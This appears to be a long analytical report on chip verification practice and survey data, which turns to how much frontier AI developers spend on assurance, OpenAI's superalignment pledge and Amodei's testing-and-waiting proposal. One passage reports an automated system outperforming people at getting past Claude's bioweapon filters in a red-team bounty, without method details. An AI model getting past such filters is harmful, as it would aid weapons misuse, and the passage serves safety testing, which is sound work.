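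The trend since 2022 is less clear. The summary of Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) mentions growing adoption of formal verification but gives no percentage. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Data Atlas* (2026) collects charts from the latest survey. Recruitment changed in 2024, so the 2024 and 2026 results are comparable with each other but only loosely with older ones. Verification Academy now says that the wording of recurring questions never changed, which contradicts what Foster wrote about the formal question in 2012.

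### Do the reported growth rates fit?

Siemens' *Part 9*, on the 2022 survey, says that the use of property checking had grown by 4.2% a year since 2012. The percentages give a lower rate. Growth from 27% to 35% in ten years is

(35 ÷ 27)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 2.6% a year

For 4.2% to be right, the 2012 share would have to be 35 ÷ 1.042¹⁰, or about 23%.

One possible explanation is that the rate really starts in 2014. Murphy (2017), in *Verification Trends*, reports that nearly 35% of projects used property checking in 2016. Foster reported that its use had grown by 31% in that survey, so the 2014 share was about 27%. This is close to the 25% that eight years of growth at 4.2% would require. For automatic tools, Siemens gives a rate of 6% a year. Eight years at that rate, ending at 32%, would require a starting share of 20%, which is about where Murphy says their use levelled off in 2016.

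The growth rates from successive surveys also conflict. Siemens' *Part 9* on the 2018 survey gives annual rates since 2012 of 5.4% for property checking and 9.2% for automatic tools. Siemens' *Part 9* on the 2020 survey gives 6.7% and 12.8%. If all these rates start from the same 2012 figures, use of property checking fell by a tenth between 2020 and 2022, and use of automatic tools by nearly a third. Siemens' 2022 post mentions no such fall, and companies had little reason to abandon tools that are easy to run.

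A change in who answered the survey seems more likely. Foster noted that North America's share of participants dropped by 11 percentage points in 2020, while Europe's and India's rose. Very small projects seldom use advanced techniques, so their number also affects the average. The share of projects using each technique is a better guide than the growth rates. These shares suggest that property checking has hardly spread since 2016, while automatic tools have gone from about a fifth of projects to about a third.

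None of these figures measures how much a project relies on proof. A team that proves one rule about one block counts the same as Intel's Core i7 team, which used proof in place of most simulation for a whole section of the processor.

### Equivalence checkers, specialists and push-button tools

Equivalence checking was the first formal technique to become routine. IBM had its own checker by the time of the 3081 mainframe, long before companies such as Chrysalis Symbolic Design began selling them to other chipmakers. Engineers could adopt these tools without learning to write rules, because one version of the design serves as the specification for the other. They also need the check on every project, whenever synthesis software turns RTL code into gates.

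Property checking remained specialist work for much longer because writing specifications and splitting up proofs took so much skill. Intel could afford a research group to work on these problems after the division bug, but most chip companies spread their costs over far fewer copies of each design.

Automatic tools avoid most of this work by checking for a few kinds of mistake that look the same in every design. A connectivity checker, for instance, confirms that blocks are wired together as intended. Other tools look for circuits that can get stuck, or for unknown values that could spread after the chip is switched on.

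A reachability checker helps with simulation. Suppose an engineer working on the two-client arbiter lists "both clients hold a grant" as a situation the tests should cover. No test will produce it, so coverage will stay below 100%. The checker can prove the situation is impossible, which lets the engineer remove it from the list without relying on anyone's judgement.

How far a tool can be automated depends on how general the question is. Murphy (2024), in *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification*, gives the example of deadlock, in which parts of a circuit wait for each other forever. Standard tools look for deadlock in a single control circuit without help, because it is simple to define there. When several control circuits interact, the definition depends on what they are for, so an engineer usually has to supply it. A network that connects dozens of blocks is harder still.

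Proof has therefore spread furthest where the task was narrow and a precise specification already existed. This fits what happened at Intel, where proof became the main way to verify arithmetic long before it helped much with control logic.

Foster has argued that automatic tools lead teams to adopt property checking. The use of automatic tools rose by 62% between 2012 and 2014, and property checking grew strongly in the next survey. He suggests that teams that had benefited from the easier tools were now learning the harder ones. The timing fits, but each survey reaches a new set of participants, so the surveys can't show whether the same teams made both changes. Property checking also didn't grow after 2016, when the use of automatic tools rose by another twelve percentage points, which suggests that automatic tools don't regularly have this effect.

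### What slowed adoption, and what helped

Foster tried to explain the slow uptake in his 2009 talk, when the latest survey figure was 19%. He said the most successful teams had people dedicated to formal work, planned their approach, kept building expertise and measured their progress. He also said the industry lacked measures of confidence, and he wanted a way to combine coverage results from different kinds of verification.

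A project manager might hear from a simulation team that coverage has risen from 80% to 90% in a month, and from a formal team that it has proved 180 of its 200 rules and found no violation of the other 20 in a search covering 40 clock ticks. The manager can't tell whether 40 ticks is nearly enough or far too few, whether the last 20 rules will take a week or a year, or whether the 200 rules cover everything the block should do. Under schedule pressure, the manager will probably put more people on simulation.

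A lack of skills still limits adoption. *Bridging The Gap* (2025), a slide deck from Synopsys, which sells formal tools, says they require strong expertise in formal methods, in writing rules and in using the tools. It adds that engineers give up when designs become more complex and they have no support. A company with only one enthusiast may therefore count as a user in one survey and not in the next.

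Murphy thinks formal verification needs a mathematical or puzzle-solving mindset that engineers have to keep exercising, and that few people could switch between it and simulation and excel at both. He believes this is why successful formal groups tend to be separate teams. Another possible reason is that companies willing to pay for a separate team may be more committed in general. Intel's Core i7 proof team was an ordinary size, but it could draw on more than a decade of earlier proofs.

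Companies without such a team can hire an outside one. Murphy's article is based on a conversation with the head of Axiomise, which sells formal verification services and benefits if companies believe outsourcing is inevitable. Much of its work is on processors that use RISC-V, a public instruction set that anyone may build chips for. Because the instructions mean the same thing on every RISC-V processor, Axiomise can write its rules once and apply them to many designs. Few other kinds of chip have a public specification that so many companies share. Axiomise reports finding more than 70 deadlocks in one core that others had already verified, and an error in the RISC-V specification.

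In the 2022 survey, property checking was much more common on designs of over 10 million gates than on smaller ones. Large projects spend more on verification and can more easily pay for specialists. But the tools can't handle a large chip all at once, and Foster wrote after the 2012 survey that general property checking did not scale well to checking how a whole chip fits together. SemiWiki recommends using formal tools on critical components and simulating the rest.

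The tools have improved too. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Fundamentals Remain Non-Negotiable In The New Verification Revolution* says they now automatically identify which logic can affect a given rule and ignore the rest, which makes many problems much smaller. Faster solvers presumably also helped, but the published adoption figures don't separate their effect from the effects of better training or easier tools. If solver speed had been the main obstacle, property checking would probably have kept spreading after 2016.

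### Language models that write rules for hardware

Language models could ease the shortage of skills, because much of a specialist's time goes into writing code and working out why a proof failed. The Nvidia section of *AI Meets Formal* (Chen, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), a presentation by engineers from Synopsys, Nvidia and Google, estimates that formal engineers spend about 25% of their time on each of these tasks, 15% on planning and 8% on getting difficult proofs to finish.

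Synopsys tested a tool that gives a language model the RTL code and the test plan, and looks up similar rules that engineers have already written. The quality score rose from 25% to 75% on a queue built from linked lists and from 15% to 61% on an arbiter combined with a switch, but it never exceeded 5% on a scheduler that passes traffic between two kinds of connection. Synopsys concluded that the tool has difficulty identifying what engineers want to verify in highly complex designs.

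The scores need some care. Synopsys calculated them as

score = 0.4 × effectiveness + 0.3 × correctness + 0.3 × coding quality

Effectiveness measures how well the rules check the intended logic. Correctness measures whether they raise false alarms, and coding quality measures whether they follow the company's style guidelines. Rules that followed the guidelines and raised no false alarms but checked nothing useful would score 60%. A reader can therefore infer little from a total of 61% about how much of the arbiter's behaviour the rules checked.

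Even a simple English rule can be hard to translate into code. In one entry in Synopsys' database of examples, the rule is that whenever there is a request, there should be a grant, and the code requires the grant in the same clock tick. The correct two-client arbiter would fail this check because it responds one tick later. Allowing for the delay would not fix the problem, because when A stops requesting while B is waiting, the arbiter spends one tick with no grant before it serves B. The English rule doesn't settle whether that idle tick is acceptable, so an engineer has to decide.

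Nvidia worked with Synopsys on a different use. Its engineers took three rules that the formal tool had failed to prove in 10 to 12 hours and had an AI agent write helper rules, which state facts about the design that might make the proof easier. The table shows the results with the most helper rules. For rules that were still unproven, it gives the number of clock ticks the tool had searched.

| Rule | Without helpers | With AI-written helpers | Usable helpers |
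|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 ticks in 12 hours | Proved in about 2 minutes | 26 of 50 |
| 2 | 30 ticks in 10 hours | 40 ticks in 4 hours | 18 of 30 |
| 3 | 37 ticks in 12 hours | 47 ticks in 4 hours | 26 of 50 |

The proof of the first rule, which concerns whether a linked list is put together correctly, is impressive. But three rules are too few to estimate how often the method works, and the slides don't explain how the engineers chose them. Nvidia says the method has great potential but needs to scale better and reach full proofs more often.

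A language model can write helper rules fairly safely, as it can the invariants described earlier, but mistakes in the main rules are harder to catch. Google's engineers describe a mode in which the agent corrects its own syntax errors and replaces rules that are true of any design or never come into play. If mutual exclusion were the arbiter's only rule, it would pass all of those checks, and client B could still wait forever.

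## Has more verification produced better chips?

The industry's surveys can't show whether more verification has produced better chips. For about two decades, roughly 30% of projects went into production on their first manufacturing round, while verification teams grew and designs became far more complex. By 2026 the share had fallen to 5%, but an unknown part of that fall comes from a change in who answers the survey.

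### First-silicon success, escapes and schedules

Engineers call a chip that goes into production without a respin a first-silicon success. FPGA projects have no equivalent, because engineers can reprogram the chip. Foster first tried counting how often a design went through the lab, but wrote in Siemens' post on the 2016 survey that he had never been convinced this was comparable to a respin. That year he began asking FPGA participants how many "non-trivial" bugs had escaped into production.

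| Survey | IC/ASIC projects with first-silicon success | FPGA projects with no non-trivial escape | Source of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2014 | About 30% | Not asked | Industry lists |
| 2016 | 33% | 22% | Industry lists |
| 2018 | 26% | 16% | Industry lists |
| 2020 | 32% | 17% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | 16% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | 13% | Sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | 2% | Sample provider |

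Most of these figures come from Siemens, including *Conclusion* (2017) for 2016 and *Part 12* for first-silicon success in 2022. The 2018 FPGA figure comes from Dempsey's *FPGA playing verification catch-up as bugs escape* (2018). The 26% for 2018 is less certain, because Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* gives earlier results of 26% and 32% but dates both to 2012. Siemens reports 32% for 2020, so the 26% probably belongs to 2018. Siemens' *Part 12* (2019) also described first-silicon success as getting worse in 2018.

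Most projects also finish late. About two-thirds of IC/ASIC projects have historically run behind schedule, and the share rose from 66% in 2022 to 75% in 2024. The share of FPGA projects that ran late was 68% in 2020 and 70% in 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 2*, on the 2022 survey. The share of FPGA projects that overran their schedules by more than half also grew between 2012 and 2022. For 2026, Verification Academy reports only that most projects were late. These figures are weak evidence about verification, since a project can be late simply because its managers promised too much.

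### The change of participants in 2024

Until 2022 the survey recruited people from industry lists. According to Verification Academy, participants since 2024 have come from a company that finds people to take surveys, and have had to answer screening questions about their experience. Siemens' *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* on the 2024 survey still describes the old lists, perhaps because it reuses earlier text.

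The new survey method reached more people responsible for whole systems, who may know about respins that an engineer who verifies one block never hears of. The projects seem to differ too. Foster reported that 69% of FPGA projects in 2020 used a chip with at least one built-in processor. By 2026, the share was 98%. Processors have become more common, but such a large rise in six years suggests the survey now reaches a different set of projects.

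Nobody can therefore tell how much of the drop from 24% in 2022 to 14% in 2024 was real. Comparisons among the older surveys are more reliable, and they show a smaller decline than the full table. Foster said the 2022 result was probably that year's biggest surprise, but it was only two points below the likely figure for 2018. If each survey had about 400 IC/ASIC participants, two surveys could differ by about six points by chance alone. The fall from 33% in 2016 to 24% in 2022 is larger than that, but the dip in 2018 might be due to chance.

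The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same kind of recruitment, so their results can be compared. Five percent of 320 IC/ASIC projects is 16 projects, and the margin of sampling error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 320) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. If the participants were a random sample, the true share was probably between 2.6% and 7.4%, well below the 14.4% of 2024. Verification Academy warns that unusually many participants skipped certain questions in 2024. But even if only 100 IC/ASIC participants had answered this one, the margin on the difference between the two years would be about 7 points, and the actual difference is 9.4.

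Sampling error therefore doesn't explain the latest fall, but a change in the mix of projects might. Processor and AI-chip projects made up more of the 2026 sample. If such chips need respins more often than others, their larger share would lower the average even if no project's chances had changed.

### Did verification keep up with complexity?

A steady success rate can hide a lot of improvement. Suppose that chips go to the factory with an average of *m* flaws serious enough to force a respin, and that these flaws occur independently of each other. The chance that a chip has none is then

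first-silicon success = e⁻ᵐ

A success rate of 30% corresponds to an average of 1.2 such flaws. If designs double in size and engineers verify each part no better than before, the average doubles to 2.4 and the success rate drops to 9%. After another doubling, it is below 1%. To stay at 30%, engineers would have to halve the number of serious flaws per unit of logic each time the design doubled. (Reused blocks make this easier than it sounds, because other projects have already tested them.)

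This model ignores differences between projects, but it fits one set of results surprisingly well. In 2024, 13% of FPGA projects had no non-trivial escapes, which under the model implies an average of about two per project. The model then predicts that 60% of projects had two or more, and Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports the same share.

In the model, the recent fall in the success rate from 30% to 5% corresponds to a rise in the average number of serious flaws per chip from 1.2 to 3.0. That is two and a half times as many flaws, although the success rate fell by a factor of six.

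Siemens similarly argues that verification improved about as fast as designs grew during the first two decades, and that the 2026 result challenges the assumption that this would continue. The causes of respins give the argument some support. In the 2018 survey, logic flaws and clocking flaws, which verification engineers work hardest to find, contributed to fewer respins than in 2012. Foster blamed the lower success rate on slow or fast signal paths, voltage drops in the chip's power wiring, and problems where digital circuits meet analogue ones.

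But if those percentages count only projects that needed a respin, they can be misleading. Suppose 40 of every 100 projects need a respin because of a logic flaw, and the total needing one for any reason rises from 65 to 75 because of analogue problems. The share of respins that involve a logic flaw then falls from 62% to 53%, although engineers are missing as many logic flaws as before.

The same history could also mean that the returns to verification were falling. Companies had far more verification engineers on each project in 2022 than in 2007, but the success rate had not risen. The surveys can't show whether the extra engineers were worth hiring, because that depends on how the later, more complex chips would have turned out with the smaller teams of 2007.

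The timing doesn't settle the question either. Verification teams grew fastest before 2014, and the success rate was still 32% in 2020. Chips may eventually have become too complex for teams that had stopped growing, or the earlier hiring may already have produced most of the possible gains. Siemens reports that verification took 49% of IC/ASIC project time in 2026, compared with 56% in 2020, so the 2026 survey doesn't show companies verifying more and getting worse results. The change of participants affects this comparison as well.

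### New kinds of chip and new chip designers

Part of the decline may come from problems outside ordinary logic verification. In 2020, many more projects than before reported respins caused by the tuning of analogue circuits, which handle smoothly varying signals such as the output of a sensor. RTL simulation doesn't model these circuits. Foster suspected an anomaly, but the 2022 survey gave the same result. He found that the most advanced manufacturing processes accounted for only about 16% of the cases. Nearly half of designs with fewer than a million gates had needed a respin because of analogue problems. SemiWiki ranks the main causes of respins in 2022 as logic flaws, analogue flaws, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work).

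Clarke reports that in 2024 the share of respins involving logic flaws was stable or falling, while flaws related to yield, reliability, safety and security were becoming more common. Safety and security flaws had declined between 2020 and 2022, so their rise is recent. The wider range of reported causes fits Foster's suggestion, in Siemens' post on the 2026 results, that verification may have outgrown its traditional definition. It could also reflect the larger number of participants who work on whole systems.

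Foster offered another explanation in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025). Carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips now design their own. He argues that many of them underestimate verification and bring habits from software, where a company can release a product quickly and fix it later. Experienced chipmakers also know from past projects which unusual cases tend to cause trouble.

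This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the average success rate could fall while established chipmakers do as well as ever. But Foster gives no separate success rate for newcomers, and he acknowledges that experienced companies are struggling too. Siemens also sells tools and training to the newcomers he describes.

Some companies expect to need a respin. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the toolmaker Synopsys says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. Many of the most advanced designs are one-off chips that a large company makes for its own use, and the company budgets for a respin.

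A company that plans for a respin has less reason to delay tape-out for more checking. In the earlier example of an advanced chip, a week's delay for checking was worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of a respin by more than 3.4 percentage points. The threshold was that low mainly because a respin would delay sales. If the launch date already allows for a second manufacturing round, a respin costs only the $15 million for masks, and the threshold rises to 17 points. The company may then sensibly tape out early and look for the remaining flaws on silicon, which runs tests far faster than simulation. Its project would still not count as a first-silicon success in the survey.

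Companies may also be giving each chip less attention. Matt Graham of Cadence, another toolmaker, says that some have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, and that nobody is hiring enough people for four times as many tape-outs.

### Do projects that verify more do better?

Foster has also compared projects within the same survey, which avoids the problem of changing samples. In 2014 he found that smaller designs achieved first-silicon success less often than larger ones, and the result held in 2016 and 2018. In Siemens' *Conclusion* (2019) he suggests that teams on small designs use less mature verification methods and that more of these designs contain analogue circuits. Staffing probably doesn't explain much of the difference, because small and large projects had similar ratios of verification engineers to designers in 2020.

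Foster also found that in 2016, IC/ASIC projects that achieved first-silicon success were more likely to use techniques such as code coverage and constrained-random simulation. FPGA projects with no non-trivial bug escapes also used more of these techniques, and he describes the differences in 2018 and 2020 as statistically significant. Clarke reports that in 2024, projects using formal verification and other advanced methods had fewer respins.

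These comparisons are the surveys' most direct evidence that verification methods help, but they record only whether a project used a technique, not how well it did so. Siemens' *Conclusion*, on the 2020 survey, points out that an inexperienced team can measure functional coverage against a poor list of situations and still count as using the technique.

Safety-critical projects follow strict development standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-254 for aircraft electronics. Foster compared these projects with others in 2016 and concluded that a process designed to ensure safety doesn't necessarily ensure quality. He reached the same conclusion about FPGA projects in 2018 and 2020. He adds that safety features are often complicated and give engineers more to verify.

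That last point applies to any comparison of this kind. Companies check their hardest projects most, so heavy checking can appear harmful even when it helps. Here is an invented example with 200 projects:

| | Light checking | Heavy checking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy projects that succeed | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Hard projects that succeed | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All projects that succeed | 42 of 100 (42%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

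Heavy checking raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points for both easy and hard projects. When the two groups are combined, it seems to lower the chance by 14 points, because most of the heavily checked projects were hard.

Comparing projects can also make verification look more effective than it is. A well-run company is likely to use more verification techniques, but it may also write clearer specifications and employ better designers. Its projects would then succeed more often even if the extra techniques did nothing. This could explain some of the link Foster found between methods and success. The link is still useful evidence, because companies probably also use mature methods on harder projects, which would make the methods look less effective than they are. The surveys don't show which error is larger.

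### What first-silicon success leaves out

A respin happens before volume production, so it delays the chip and costs the company money, but it may spare customers a flaw. Suppose two companies each find the same three flaws in their first silicon. One corrects them and manufactures the chip again. The other works around them with firmware that slows the chip down, then starts selling it. Only the second company is counted as having first-silicon success, even though its customers get a worse chip.

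The measure also counts all respins the same, whether they change one metal layer or require a new set of masks, and whether the original chip used slightly too much power or corrupted data. Flaws that customers discover years later don't affect the figure.

The FPGA question about escapes is a closer measure of what customers receive. The trend is also bad, with the share of projects that had at least one non-trivial escape rising from 78% in 2016 to 98% in 2026. However, participants decide what counts as non-trivial, and a company that follows its products closely after release will learn of more escapes than one that doesn't. Escapes also vary widely in how much work they take to correct. Some FPGA owners can load a correction easily, but if engineers have to open a military or aerospace system to load it, they must validate the whole system again.

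### Data that would settle the question

Siemens could measure the effect of the new recruitment method by using the old and new methods in the same year. It could also publish success rates separately for newcomers and experienced companies, and ask whether each respin was planned. These steps would help explain the decline, but they would not show what an extra month of verification achieves.

To answer this question, researchers would need records from inside chip companies, ideally covering several generations of a product at the same company. The records would include the hours spent on each block, the methods used, how much of the code was new, the flaws found at each stage, the cost of every respin and the errata published later. Companies already keep much of this information, as Intel did for the Pentium 4, but they have little reason to show it to competitors.

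A company could also run an experiment on individual blocks. Suppose it took 40 similar blocks and gave 20 of them, chosen at random, an extra month of verification. If the other 20 blocks later turned out to have 40 flaws in total, and the blocks with the extra month had only 20, the difference would be larger than chance would usually produce. An advanced chip may contain a hundred or more blocks, so a large chipmaker could run this experiment on a single project. Comparing whole chips would be impractical, because reliably detecting a rise in first-silicon success from 30% to 40% would take about 350 chips with extra verification and 350 without.

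## How much do frontier AI developers spend on assurance, and what would be realistic?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, don't appear to publish how much they spend on assurance. Assurance is all the work of finding out whether a system behaves acceptably and justifying confidence that it does. It may take between a fifth and a half of the working time of the people who develop the models, though this rough estimate rests mostly on assumptions. Its share of spending is probably much smaller, because these companies spend more on computing power than on staff.

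### What counts as assurance

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it gives good answers. Nobody writes down what each weight should do, so developers have to learn how the model behaves largely by testing it. The table uses an invented company with 2,000 technical staff to show how the total grows as the definition of assurance widens.

| Work included | What people do | Staff, or equivalent | Running share |
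|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, red-teaming and outside testing | Measure dangerous abilities and try to make the model misbehave | 60 | 3% |
| Alignment and interpretability research | Find ways to train models to behave as intended, and study how they work inside | 100 | 8% |
| Monitoring and safeguards | Watch the model in use and block misuse | 120 | 14% |
| Security | Stop people from stealing the weights or tampering with them | 120 | 20% |
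| Checks by everyone else | 1,600 people spend a fifth of their time on checks | 320 | 36% |

The same company could truthfully report spending 3% or 36% on assurance, depending on what it counts. Some of these categories are also debatable. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is arguably design, while testing whether it refuses is verification. Security protects the public, but a company would pay for much of it anyway to keep competitors from copying its product.

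The table also leaves out tests of whether a new model is better at tasks such as writing programs. Chip engineers would call them verification, but people who worry about AI safety usually don't count them.

### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that its staff grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Personnel cost $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Neither article separates safety spending from other spending.

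The most specific staffing evidence is about transfers at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that dozens of technical staff had moved from teams that make models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including some of the most senior, according to a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), *AI*. Parekh doesn't say how many people already worked in those areas.

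Information about testing time is just as patchy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, compares people with an automated system at getting past the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic offered people rewards for succeeding between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the automated system matched the best human attempt once and beat it 23 times. It took 24 to 48 hours, and the people took weeks to months. Anthropic designed the system and judged the results itself.

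Testing time seems to have fallen at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside testers were getting only days to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023.

Independent indexes grade what companies do and disclose, but they can't measure spending that companies keep private. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies in the summer of 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives scores of 2.66 for Anthropic (a C+), 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index found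 large AI companies weakening important safety commitments.

None of the three companies seems to have disclosed its total assurance staff, the share of its computing power that assurance uses, or its total payments to outside testers. Google DeepMind's costs are especially hard to see because it is part of Alphabet, a much larger company.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years.

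The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that it had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because "secured to date" fixed the amount at its 2023 level. Suppose a company's computing power triples every year. After three years it has 27 times as much, and 20% of the original amount is 0.7% of the new total. The pledge also had no schedule that outsiders could check, and nobody independent could report whether OpenAI was meeting it.

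### Applying the chip calculation to an AI developer

The formula that gave about 75% for chip projects also works for an AI developer, with assurance staff in place of verification engineers and other technical staff in place of designers.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees include salespeople, lawyers and others who don't develop models. The table assumes that 2,000 people do. This number and the other inputs are guesses, chosen to give a wide range.

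| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff who develop models | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, assurance staff | 200 | 500 |
| Time that the others spend on checks | 10% | 30% |
| Assurance as a share of technical effort | 19% | 48% |
| Assurance as a share of all 5,300 employees' effort | 7% | 18% |

In both cases, nearly half of the assurance effort comes from people whose main job is something else. A company that counted only its safety teams would therefore report 10% or 25%. Nobody outside the company knows how these researchers divide their time, and many of the researchers may not know either.

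If the recent transfers total 150 people who now work only on assurance, they would raise assurance's share of technical effort by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Assurance's share of spending depends mostly on computing. In the low case, if assurance accounts for 7% of Anthropic's personnel costs and 1% of its computing costs, it would account for about 3% of the two combined. In the high case, with 18% of personnel costs and 10% of computing costs, it would account for about 12%. Computing also matters because AI models now do some of the checking. Parekh reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models did much of the finding. That work uses computing power but hardly appears in a headcount.

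### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend a much larger share of their AI research and development budgets, at least one third, on safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the methods behind today's AI, wrote it with colleagues.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argued that companies were racing to make AI more capable while safety research lagged far behind, with only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications on safety. Some unsolved problems, such as seeing inside a model or overseeing one that knows more than its overseers, will not go away just because models improve. Companies also have a reason to neglect these problems, because they collect the profits from AI while other people bear much of the harm. The paper's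 proposal to spend at least a third of AI R&D budgets on safety reflects a judgement about priorities, not a calculation of how much risk each extra dollar would remove.

Whether a company already meets the target of one third of technical effort depends on what it counts. If it counts the checking that all staff do, the target lies about halfway between the low and high cases. If it counts only assurance staff, the imaginary company needs 667 of them, and even the high case has 500.

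The target is more demanding when measured in money. Suppose half of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on research and training, and 2,000 employees earning the company's average pay worked on them. The research budget for those six months would be about $5.7 billion, and a third of that would be $1.9 billion.

Anthropic could pay that for a while. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that the company had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It had also committed to $637 billion in computing costs, many of which it must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

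Experienced people may be harder to find than money. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed a deadline for two experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September to focus on more basic security improvements first. A company that doubled its safety budget in a year might spend much of the increase on computing power without having good experiments to run on it.

### Amodei's plan for testing and waiting

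In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes rules about what developers must do and when, without setting a budget share. He thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead, but that companies need to slow down enough to develop it safely. His outline for a US law has five parts, which Parekh summarises:

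- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers would test each model, and could block its release or further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
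- Models that reached certain levels of ability could not be trained further or released without matching progress in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to interrupt a feedback loop. A model that speeds up AI research can help build a better model, which speeds up research even more. People may not have time to test one generation before it helps build the next. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, and its researchers can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

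How much research a company loses by waiting depends on how much the new model speeds research up. Suppose a company finishes a model every 120 days, and each one lets its researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the one before. Without a wait, they would do in 120 days what used to take 120 × 1.5 = 180. With a 14-day wait, they would do what used to take 14 + 106 × 1.5 = 173 days, or 4% less. A 60-day wait would reduce their research by 17%, and a 90-day wait by 25%. If the new model made research five times as fast, a 14-day wait would reduce it by 9% and a 90-day wait by 60%. The rule therefore holds companies back most when AI is accelerating research most, which is when Amodei wants them to slow down.

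Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Parekh adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei describes these voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

### Cost, competition and capture

Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to build more powerful AI, thinks 14 days is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability, an assumption he calls optimistic. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days.

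Companies have the opposite worry, that any wait will let a competitor overtake them. According to Parekh, Amodei says that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A 90-day wait could erase a company's whole lead over an American rival that didn't wait. If a law made them all wait, none would lose its place to another American company, but Chinese companies could catch up. This is one reason Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports to China.

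Anthropic's behaviour shows how strong this pressure is. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the company's October share-sale filing as saying that, apart from accepting outside evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates how much the company would pay for safety. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally announced the 14-day wait and the six-week delay. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors didn't treat a delay of this size as a disaster.

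Other critics suspect that large companies want rules that smaller ones can't afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's earlier call for mandatory testing would bring accusations that he was trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Testing does burden smaller companies more if it costs every company the same amount. At $200 million a year, it would take 2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $1 billion one.

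Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small firm would be exempt until it started to catch up. It would then have to pay the full cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor. The government could reduce this problem by funding the tests through a levy on each developer's revenue. Somebody would still have to compare the harm from weaker competition with the harm that the tests prevent.

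Congress has not acted so far. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) says this could change when the Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though the White House may still object.

### Why a developer may gain from checking less

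A flaw found late can delay a chip company by months, but an AI developer can often retrain the model, add a filter or go back to the previous version. When a fix is this cheap, another week of checking rarely saves the company more money than it costs.

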